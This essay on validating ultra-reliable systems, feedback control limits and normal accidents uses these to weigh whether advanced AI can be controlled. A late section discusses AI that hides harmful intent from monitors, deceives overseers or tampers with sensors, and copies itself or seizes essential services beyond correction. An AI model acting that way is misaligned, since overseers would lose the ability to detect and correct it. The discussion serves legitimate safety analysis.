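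Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, independently reached the same conclusion, writing that "no solution exists, at present, for the validation of ultra-high dependability" in systems that rely on complex software. Society could do without such systems, accept them with limited confidence, or set a less demanding target and defend it openly as an acceptable risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought this conclusion still held, although cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

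They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit varies with the system and the evidence available. Regulators had meanwhile set stricter targets. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on, and a newer British reactor design needed one in a billion.

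A system may be much safer than its tests can show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, assumed that testing could establish a rate of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours for each of 100 critical systems on an airliner. If the systems failed that often and every failure caused a crash, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide, compared with the actual figure of about 40 from all causes.

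### Evidence from outside the test

An assessor may have reason to trust a design before testing it, for instance because the same team's earlier products worked. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses such evidence as a *prior*, a probability assigned before the test, and then revises it using the results. A strong prior can greatly shorten a test, but whoever relies on one has to justify it, because a claim of one failure in a billion hours may then depend mostly on the prior.

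Formal proof is one source of such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof is evidence that the program has no faults of a given kind, rather than that it fails at some small rate. This is an advantage, because a program without dangerous faults will meet any target, however strict. But to judge how much to trust a proof, an assessor would need to know how often "proved" properties later turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording this.

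Reliability analysis, like proof, works better on simple designs. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that it is manageable only for a few components with simple interactions. A designer who cannot verify a complicated controller can sometimes add a simple one alongside it, such as a circuit that shuts a machine down when the pressure gets too high.

Another answer to the testing problem is to learn from many units in service. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a regulator initially needs enough evidence for perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole life of the type. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet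 is larger.

Bishop adds that people repair software after it fails. If each failure gives engineers a one in ten chance of finding and removing the fault, the fault will cause ten failures on average, however large the fleet grows, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each repair. If pilots and backup systems prevent an accident in 999 out of 1,000 failures, one dangerous fault will cause an average of 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime. If repairs are delayed by three months and the fleet keeps flying, the average rises to 0.021. Over 16 million flying hours, that is 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target.

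The calculation assumes that there is only one dangerous fault and that repairs add no new ones. Bishop acknowledges that early passengers might face a higher risk than later ones and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. The calculation also depends on surviving the first failures and learning from them, which Yudkowsky and Soares fear would not be possible with a superintelligence.

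### Working out the risk from the parts

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is a way to estimate how often accidents too rare to observe would happen. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which combinations of further failures would let it continue, and estimate the probability of each. They often draw the combinations as a *fault tree*, with the accident at the top and the individual failures at the bottom.

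An emergency cooling system with two pumps and one power supply fails if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail. In this example, the power supply fails one time in 10,000 when needed, and each pump one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Adding the chance of a power failure gives about two in 10,000. If the plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years, the fault tree gives an expected rate of one failure in 50,000 years. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but a few hundred trials would give a fair estimate of a pump's failure rate.

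The result depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the tree's predicted failure rate rises to about once in 8,500 years.

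Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often multiply small probabilities in this way and then ignore the risk. Some of the probabilities are only manufacturers' assertions, and they assume proper maintenance, which organisations tend to neglect. A tree also leaves out any event its authors did not think of, including many accidents caused by unforeseen interactions.

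Kroll and colleagues argue that before many famous disasters, some of the people involved knew the hazards well but could not get others to act. For example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters could fail, so a better fault tree would not have done much to stop the agency from launching Challenger in 1986.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

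Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare such estimates with experience. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published for the American nuclear regulator in 1975, analysed two plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five have melted in large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

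Five cores in 20,000 reactor-years is one in 4,000, five times the predicted rate. Some analysts would reduce the count to two by treating Fukushima as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and leaving out Chernobyl, because its Soviet design differed greatly from the plants in the study. If the predicted rate were correct, one accident would be expected, and the probability of two or more would be about 26 per cent, and of three or more about 8 per cent. Two accidents would therefore be unremarkable, but three would be a reason to doubt the prediction. Other analysts would raise the count by including partial melts in early, smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

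Each of these choices is defensible, but after an accident analysts can nearly always find some way in which the plant was unusual. Counting Fukushima as one accident also means accepting that its reactors shared a cause of failure, which an analysis of each reactor on its own would miss. However, operators changed their plants after every major accident, so the historical average may overstate the present risk.

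The record is also too short to confirm the lower figures that designers now give for new reactors, often one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years or better. By the 3/t rule, even 20,000 reactor-years without a melt would have supported a claim of only one melt in about 6,700 reactor-years. Confirming an accurate estimate from operating experience will take a very long time, although experience can reveal one that is far too optimistic.

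### Driverless cars

In the United States in 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate, to show that they were as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars had some fatal crashes, showing that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about five billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

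Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275 million miles, taking prior evidence into account. They supposed that an assessor was 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that a car was 100 times safer than a human driver. Such confidence might come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers had verified separately. For the assessor's remaining doubt, they made the most pessimistic assumption, that the car was only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

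Raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent means improving the odds from nine to one to 19 to one, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who started with 10 per cent confidence would have to improve the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. The difference of some 400 million miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. No amount of clean driving could support a claim that the car was more than 100 times safer, because the prior gave no grounds for one.

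Companies did not wait for such evidence before carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs these taxis in several American cities, had its researchers' peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than the researchers' benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The analysis was not independent of the company, but the difference is large.

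It is much less informative about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, and the chance of none would be better than even. Zero deaths or one would therefore be compatible with a car that was much safer than a human driver or somewhat less safe. It would take nearly five times the distance just to reach the RAND figure for equality.

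Researchers could estimate deaths from injuries, which are more common, by assuming that both fall in the same proportion. That is reasonable if self-driving cars avoid every sort of crash equally well. But a car may be excellent at ordinary junctions and still have a rare fault that human drivers don't have, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry. Every car in the fleet would share that fault because they all run the same software.

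The quality of the records matters as well as the mileage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's plan. It can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If the log gives only the total number of failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were of each kind, and they show that even cautious use of such a log can dangerously overstate the software's reliability. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had kept going.

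### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system under test is the one people will use. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software, and every new version needs some road testing. If this is taken literally, each update resets t in the 3/t rule to zero. That seems excessive for an update that only corrects a spelling mistake, but a small change can have a large effect, as the late change to seL4 had on its proof.

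Zhao and colleagues calculated how far evidence from an old version of a car can count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs another 19 million. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more miles than the old one because the assessor had a strong separate reason to trust the old version, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

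Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that developers often treat old evidence as either fully valid or worthless. They calculated how much evidence carries over when the same car moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter traffic situations without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would add less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable. They left changes to the car's software for later work.

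Companies also have an incentive to claim that old evidence still applies. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

The problem is worse for a self-modifying system. If a single machine rewrote itself every day and an assessor discarded the evidence from earlier versions, a day without failures would show only that its failure rate was no more than one in eight hours. With 10,000 copies changing together, a day without failures would support a claim of no more than one failure in 80,000 hours, but the aviation target is about 12,500 times stricter. To carry evidence over from one version to the next, the assessor would need good grounds from outside the test for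 believing that each new version was no worse than the last.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, unchanging safety mechanism, separate from the learning software, might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the rest of the car changes. They call this only a first approximation, because each change to the learning software also changes the mistakes that the mechanism has to catch. For example, an emergency brake that caught every mistake made by last year's software may not catch the new ones.

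## Can a system be controlled if it cannot be predicted?

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control an advanced AI, partly because it is unpredictable. Some systems are unpredictable beyond a certain point because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless. But pilots have flown aircraft that would tumble within a second or two without an onboard computer correcting each error before it grew.

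### Why forecasts run out

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the machine had stored 0.506127. By the second simulated month, the new run no longer resembled the old one. Although the program contained no randomness, it had *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*, the defining feature of chaos, in which two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes.

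If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the error in the first measurement and Δ is the largest error the user can accept. Suppose that errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A thermometer network accurate to 0.1 degrees then gives a forecast within 3.2 degrees for ten days, since the error doubles five times. Instruments ten times as accurate would add (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement would add only another 6.6.

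The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours. Most meteorologists put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. AI models have improved forecasts and greatly reduced the computing they need, but they have not removed this limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The American weather agency introduced several in December 2025, and said one of them extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. In a 2025 experiment, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from Google's GraphCast model, but they did so by adjusting the starting conditions to fit weather that had already happened. Models of this kind also tend to understate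 how fast tiny errors grow, so the result may be due more to GraphCast than to how the atmosphere behaves.

A system's average behaviour can remain predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Madrid on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. That is enough for many purposes, and a controller can often work with even less information.

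### How feedback copes

In a simple hypothetical example, a drone has to fly along a line. Without correction, its distance from the line doubles every second, and gusts that nobody can forecast add up to 1 centimetre each second. Doubling alone would turn an error of 1 centimetre into more than 10 metres in ten seconds. If a controller measures the distance x every second and pushes the drone back by 1.5x, the next error is 2x − 1.5x plus the gust, or half the old error plus at most 1 centimetre. A drone that starts within 2 centimetres of the line will therefore stay within 2 centimetres for as long as the controller works. Nobody can predict where in that band the drone will be a minute from now, but the controller needs only the current distance to keep it there.

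If each measurement arrives a second late, the same rule makes the drone swing across the line in ever wider arcs, and no other multiple of the late measurement works either. The controller can still hold the drone within 5 centimetres of the line if it stores its last push and uses it to estimate where the drone is now. This controller therefore needs a forecast, but only one as long as the delay.

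The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, depended on this kind of correction. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture by a Honeywell control engineer, explains that the aircraft's lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rose slightly, the lift increased and pushed it up further. Designers accept this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and works against the wings.

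In some conditions, the X-29's errors grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. The formula for the forecast horizon applies to any exponential growth, even in a system that is not chaotic, like the X-29. A tenfold better measurement would have extended the forecast by 0.38 seconds. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

The X-29's gyroscopes measured how fast the nose was turning. A computer compared this with what the pilot had asked for and calculated a correction, and hydraulic rams moved surfaces on the wings, tail and nose. The changed airflow pushed the nose back, and the gyroscopes measured the result. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), a NASA re-examination of Stein's analysis, reports that the computer corrected the pitch 40 times a second. An error could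 grow by only about 16 per cent between corrections. The two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992, and Stein reports that the programme ended without incident.

### The price of correction

One limit on feedback, even when every part works, is the strength of the controls. In a simplified example, an aircraft's nose drifts away from its target at 6 times its current error per second, and the control surfaces can push it back at no more than 12 degrees per second. At an error of 1 degree, the drift is 6 degrees per second and the controls can correct it. At 2 degrees they can only match the drift, and beyond that no controller can bring the nose back, whatever its program. Stein states the general rule that an unstable system with limited controls can be stable only within some region around its target.

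The speed of the controls also matters. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and another Gripen crashed in 1993, both because of oscillations that grew when the control surfaces could not move as fast as the computer commanded. Engineers redesigned the software twice, and the aircraft went into production. Stein estimates that the Chernobyl reactor's power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second in the final runaway, about a third of the X-29's rate, but the control rods moved far too slowly to stop it. Later investigators found that the rods' graphite ends had also increased the reaction at first.

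Another limit, *Bode's integral*, applies even to small disturbances. Engineers describe a feedback loop by its sensitivity S, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance. The factor depends on the disturbance's frequency ω. Where S is 0.5, the loop halves disturbances, and where S is 1.5 it makes them half as large again. For any linear loop whose response dies away fast enough at high frequencies,

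∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the system's unstable growth rates).

For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. A controller that halves disturbances over a band 10 radians per second wide must amplify them elsewhere, for instance by 10 per cent over a band about 73 radians per second wide. (One cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second.) For an unstable system the total is positive, so amplification must exceed suppression. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of any.

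In theory the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. In practice, hardware stops responding predictably above some frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*. He put it at 40 radians per second for the X-29, and assumed that the designers wanted good suppression up to 3. The smallest possible peak in sensitivity is then

exp[(π × 6 + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73,

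close to the 1.75 that Stein gives. At the worst frequencies, then, the best possible controller would still have amplified disturbances by 73 per cent. For a stable aircraft with the same hardware, the figure would have been 8 per cent. Several teams argued for years over why they could not meet the military's usual safety margins before they accepted that nobody could, and the X-29 flew under a special exemption.

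Grauer confirms the general picture but corrects some details. The figure of 40 was about right, but Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computer. It came mainly from the hydraulic actuators, and the fuselage began to bend only at about 70 radians per second. The control program had raised the limit from about 25, so it depended on the software as well as the hardware. The real aircraft was also less robust than Stein's curves suggest. In one detailed model, with a growth rate of 5.12, the peak was 2.7, whereas Stein's method gives a minimum of 1.61. On Grauer's figures for that model, an extra delay of about 43 milliseconds would have made the aircraft unstable. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

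### How much does a controller have to know?

A controller may also fail because it has too few ways to respond. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out this limit in the 1950s as the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose that each disturbance would lead to a different outcome if the response stayed the same. A controller that faces 12 disturbances with only three responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four (12/3). It needs 12 responses to hold the outcome constant.

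Many regulators get by with far fewer, because different disturbances call for the same remedy. A thermostat needs only two, on and off.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby also argued that a regulator that works from errors can never be perfect. If it were, the error would always be zero, and the regulator would have no information about the disturbances. This is correct and explains why the drone stays within 2 centimetres of its line rather than exactly on it.

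The *good regulator theorem*, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, has caused more confusion. It is usually summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the proof, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes, making them as consistent as possible. Conant and Ashby show that such a regulator gains nothing by varying its response to a given state, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to that state in the same way. They call this mapping from states to responses a model.

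Critics such as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth object that this is a very weak sense of "model". The rule "if cold, turn the heating on; if warm, turn it off" qualifies. If one response suits every state, a regulator that always does the same thing also qualifies. The theorem does not require the regulator to represent the system's inner workings or forecast its behaviour, and it covers only the best possible regulators. A regulator can also meet the definition by producing uniformly bad outcomes, as a heater does if it keeps a room at exactly 50 degrees.

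Control engineers have a stronger result, the *internal model principle* of the 1970s. A linear controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a persistent disturbance if it is to cancel that disturbance completely and keep doing so when the system's properties shift a little. For instance, an autopilot can cancel a steady crosswind without a model of the whole atmosphere, but it has to accumulate past errors, which amounts to a model of a constant disturbance.

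### When the corrections make things worse

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving some 55 million people without power. ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, set up an expert panel. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) describes the first blackout of its kind in Europe, in which the voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another.

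The voltage in a grid depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Heavily loaded power lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones produce it. Conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes. Spain's wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they were generating, regardless of the voltage.

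Half an hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate across the grid. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by an electrical engineer at Imperial College London, traces the first oscillation to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a familiar swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators damped both with measures that included reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and cutting exports to France. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within Spain's limits, but those limits were close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

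| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
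| 12:33:30 | No voltage remains |

The final time comes from a Spanish government committee's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). Only 33 seconds separate it from the Granada disconnection.

Some of the feedback came too late. Spain had *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Transformers that could adjust the voltage also acted only after a built-in delay, meant to prevent needless switching.

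Other responses raised the voltage further. When a solar plant disconnected because of high voltage, it protected its own equipment but stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage for its neighbours, which then disconnected too. The grid's frequency fell as generation was lost, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. This *load shedding* is the right response to a shortage of power, but Bialek points out that the customers had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage again. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that its defence systems worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

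Better prediction might have helped, but Bialek says the rise in voltage was not unexpected and puts more weight on inadequate voltage control. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous control, few of them in the south, and some delivered less than the rules required. Portugal, which required its wind and solar plants to help regulate voltage, had no voltage problem of its own until the collapse in Spain brought down its grid. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, so fixing any one of them might not have prevented it, but the report says the remedies can be deployed with existing technology. Spain has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

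Feedback control depends on measurement, and poor measurement was also part of the problem. The causes of many of the disconnections are still unknown, partly because the operators could not observe small generators such as rooftop solar panels.

### Do the theorems rule out control of AI?

Yampolskiy argues that these results apply directly to superintelligence, because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate regulator. He writes that people cannot model a superintelligence, and that Ashby showed a successful regulator needs a model. But Conant and Ashby's theorem requires only a suitable response to each state. A guard who cuts an AI's network connection whenever it contacts an unapproved address has a "model" in this sense without understanding anything about how the AI thinks.

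The guard must still recognise the states that call for action. If an AI behaves identically when it is safe and when it is waiting for a chance to do harm, no rule based on its behaviour can distinguish the two cases. Control theory has the same problem, and engineers call such states *unobservable*. The problem is worse for an AI that might deceive its overseers. Control theorists can design for the worst possible disturbance of a given size, but they normally assume that the disturbance cannot tamper with the sensors or persuade the operator to ignore them.

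Yampolskiy also appeals to requisite variety. He argues that an AI facing the almost unlimited possibilities of the real world would need an equally wide range of responses to stay safe, and that nobody could limit the outputs of such a general system without losing that range. This is a fair objection to an overseer who tries to counter each action separately, but one response can deal with many dangers, as the thermostat's does. An overseer can switch off an AI on a test computer without knowing what it was about to do wrong. Switching it off is harder if the AI is running something that people depend on. Nobody would switch off the X-29's computer in flight, and switching off a power grid causes a blackout. Designers can also reduce the variety by letting the AI do less, though this makes it somewhat less useful.

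Bode's integral applies least well to AI systems. It concerns linear systems whose properties stay fixed, and nobody has measured an unstable growth rate for a language model, let alone for one that rewrites itself. The comparison between how fast errors grow and how fast someone can correct them still applies. An AI agent may take thousands of actions while a person reads a report about the first. Automatic monitors could narrow that gap, though they would need to be trustworthy themselves.

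The limit on the strength of controls supports pessimism better than any of the theorems Yampolskiy quotes. An AI that had copied itself widely or gained control of essential services might be beyond correction by people, like the aircraft once its nose has drifted more than 2 degrees. Feedback offers no protection if nobody notices an error until it is past that point. Whether AI has such a point, and how much warning would come before it, depends on the AI systems themselves and cannot be determined from control theory.

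In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators cannot reliably forecast what AI systems will do and should design rules that respond to new information. But they warn that by the time anyone understands a system's effects, it may be too late to intervene, much as closing borders does little once a disease has spread. They therefore favour acting early on incomplete evidence. They add that existing frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, have procedures for changing the rules but do not specify what information should trigger a change.

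## Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

Feedback works only if whoever makes the corrections knows what state the system is in. In 1979 the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misjudged its state for more than two hours, and their corrections turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew on this accident to develop a theory that some systems are bound to fail in such ways, however carefully people run them. If he is right, there are grounds for pessimism about controlling AI that don't depend on theorems about computation.

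### Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a closed loop, at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. This water passed its heat to a second loop, where steam drove the turbine. Operators controlled the pressure in the first loop using a cushion of steam above the water in the pressuriser, a tank connected to that loop.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the pumps supplying the second loop stopped shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that worked some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. With nothing to carry its heat away, the water in the first loop expanded and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive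 decay still produced about 6 per cent of the earlier heat.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, although the light did not measure the valve's position.

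Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and their instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the plant. They shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute. Soon afterwards, the pressure fell so far that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the level there stayed high while the reactor was losing water.

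Other signs pointed to the open valve, but each seemed to have another explanation. According to one of the plant's procedures, a temperature of 93°C in the pipe below the valve meant that it was open. The crew were used to readings of about that level because one of the valves had been leaking slightly, and they attributed that morning's higher readings, up to about 140°C, to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, so the crew switched them off to protect them. The top of the reactor core was soon out of the water and overheating. A backup valve was finally closed at 6:22. One operator testified that the crew had run out of other ideas, and witnesses disagreed about who had suggested closing it.

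The reactor building held in most of the radioactive material, but the Commission estimated the financial cost at one to two billion dollars. It found that the operators' actions were the main reason a small incident became a serious accident, and that poor training and confusing written procedures contributed to those actions. The industry had concentrated on breaks in very large pipes, which need an automatic response, and had neglected small leaks that people would have to diagnose. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators in a similar accident had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. Given these deficiencies, the Commission was convinced that such an accident "was eventually inevitable".

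### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The Commission thought the accident was inevitable because of faults that people could correct, whereas Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), blamed the way the plant was built. A better indicator might have prevented this accident, but he expected small failures to combine eventually in another way that nobody had foreseen.

He held that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, a leak from the pressuriser made the whole loop look too full. The second is *tight coupling*, which lets trouble spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

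The opposite of a complex interaction is a *linear* one, in which a failure affects the next step in an obvious way. Perrow describes a dam as linear but tightly coupled, because engineers can easily understand why a part has failed but can't stop the failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled. A change in one department may have odd effects on another, but there is usually time to deal with them. Perrow charted industries on these two dimensions and argued that each corner of the chart suits a different kind of authority.

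| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: central authority | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions: both central and local authority |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing: either kind | Universities, research firms, mining: local authority |

Tightly coupled systems need central authority because there is no time for discussion, and staff must carry out prepared responses immediately and without question. Interactively complex systems need local authority because nobody can prepare a response to an event nobody has imagined, so the people closest to the trouble must be free to investigate and improvise. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of authority, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both at once. The Three Mile Island crew followed their training when they cut off the water, but they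 would have had to depart from it to save the reactor.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. He also thought that extra safeguards might cause new kinds of accident by adding complexity. He concluded that people should give up complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents could be catastrophic, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

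### The reply from the flight deck

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They observed American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, and the grid and nuclear plant of a Californian electricity company. The psychologist Karl Weick later joined them.

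On the carriers, they found that authority shifted between people. The navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people, overseen by a senior officer, shared control of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from this school, reports that the organisations had different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods, and that the best of them were "nearly error free". Changing structures in this way was a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma. Weick added that a strong shared culture could partly replace central command, because people who share the same priorities will make compatible decisions without waiting for orders.

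Weick and his colleagues later listed five habits that they credited for the safety record. Members of these organisations worry about failure even when things are going well, and they distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to the work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. La Porte and Paula Consolini also stressed that leaders treated safety as a goal equal to performance, and that staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

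It isn't clear how safe an organisation has to be to count as highly reliable. Roberts proposed asking how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation would pass this test. A dangerous plant that could fail in any second of the day has 86,400 chances to fail daily, so it could have an accident every day and still pass. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and by that measure, they note, landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

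### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. The weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow because the system that controlled them was complex and tightly coupled, yet there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Sagan searched the records for dangers that this apparent success might have hidden.

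Scott Sagan found many near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order to launch. Pilots were about to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove towards them flashing his headlights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way to Florida because they were running a test tape of an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon.

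In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communication link. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed on the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would in a real attack.

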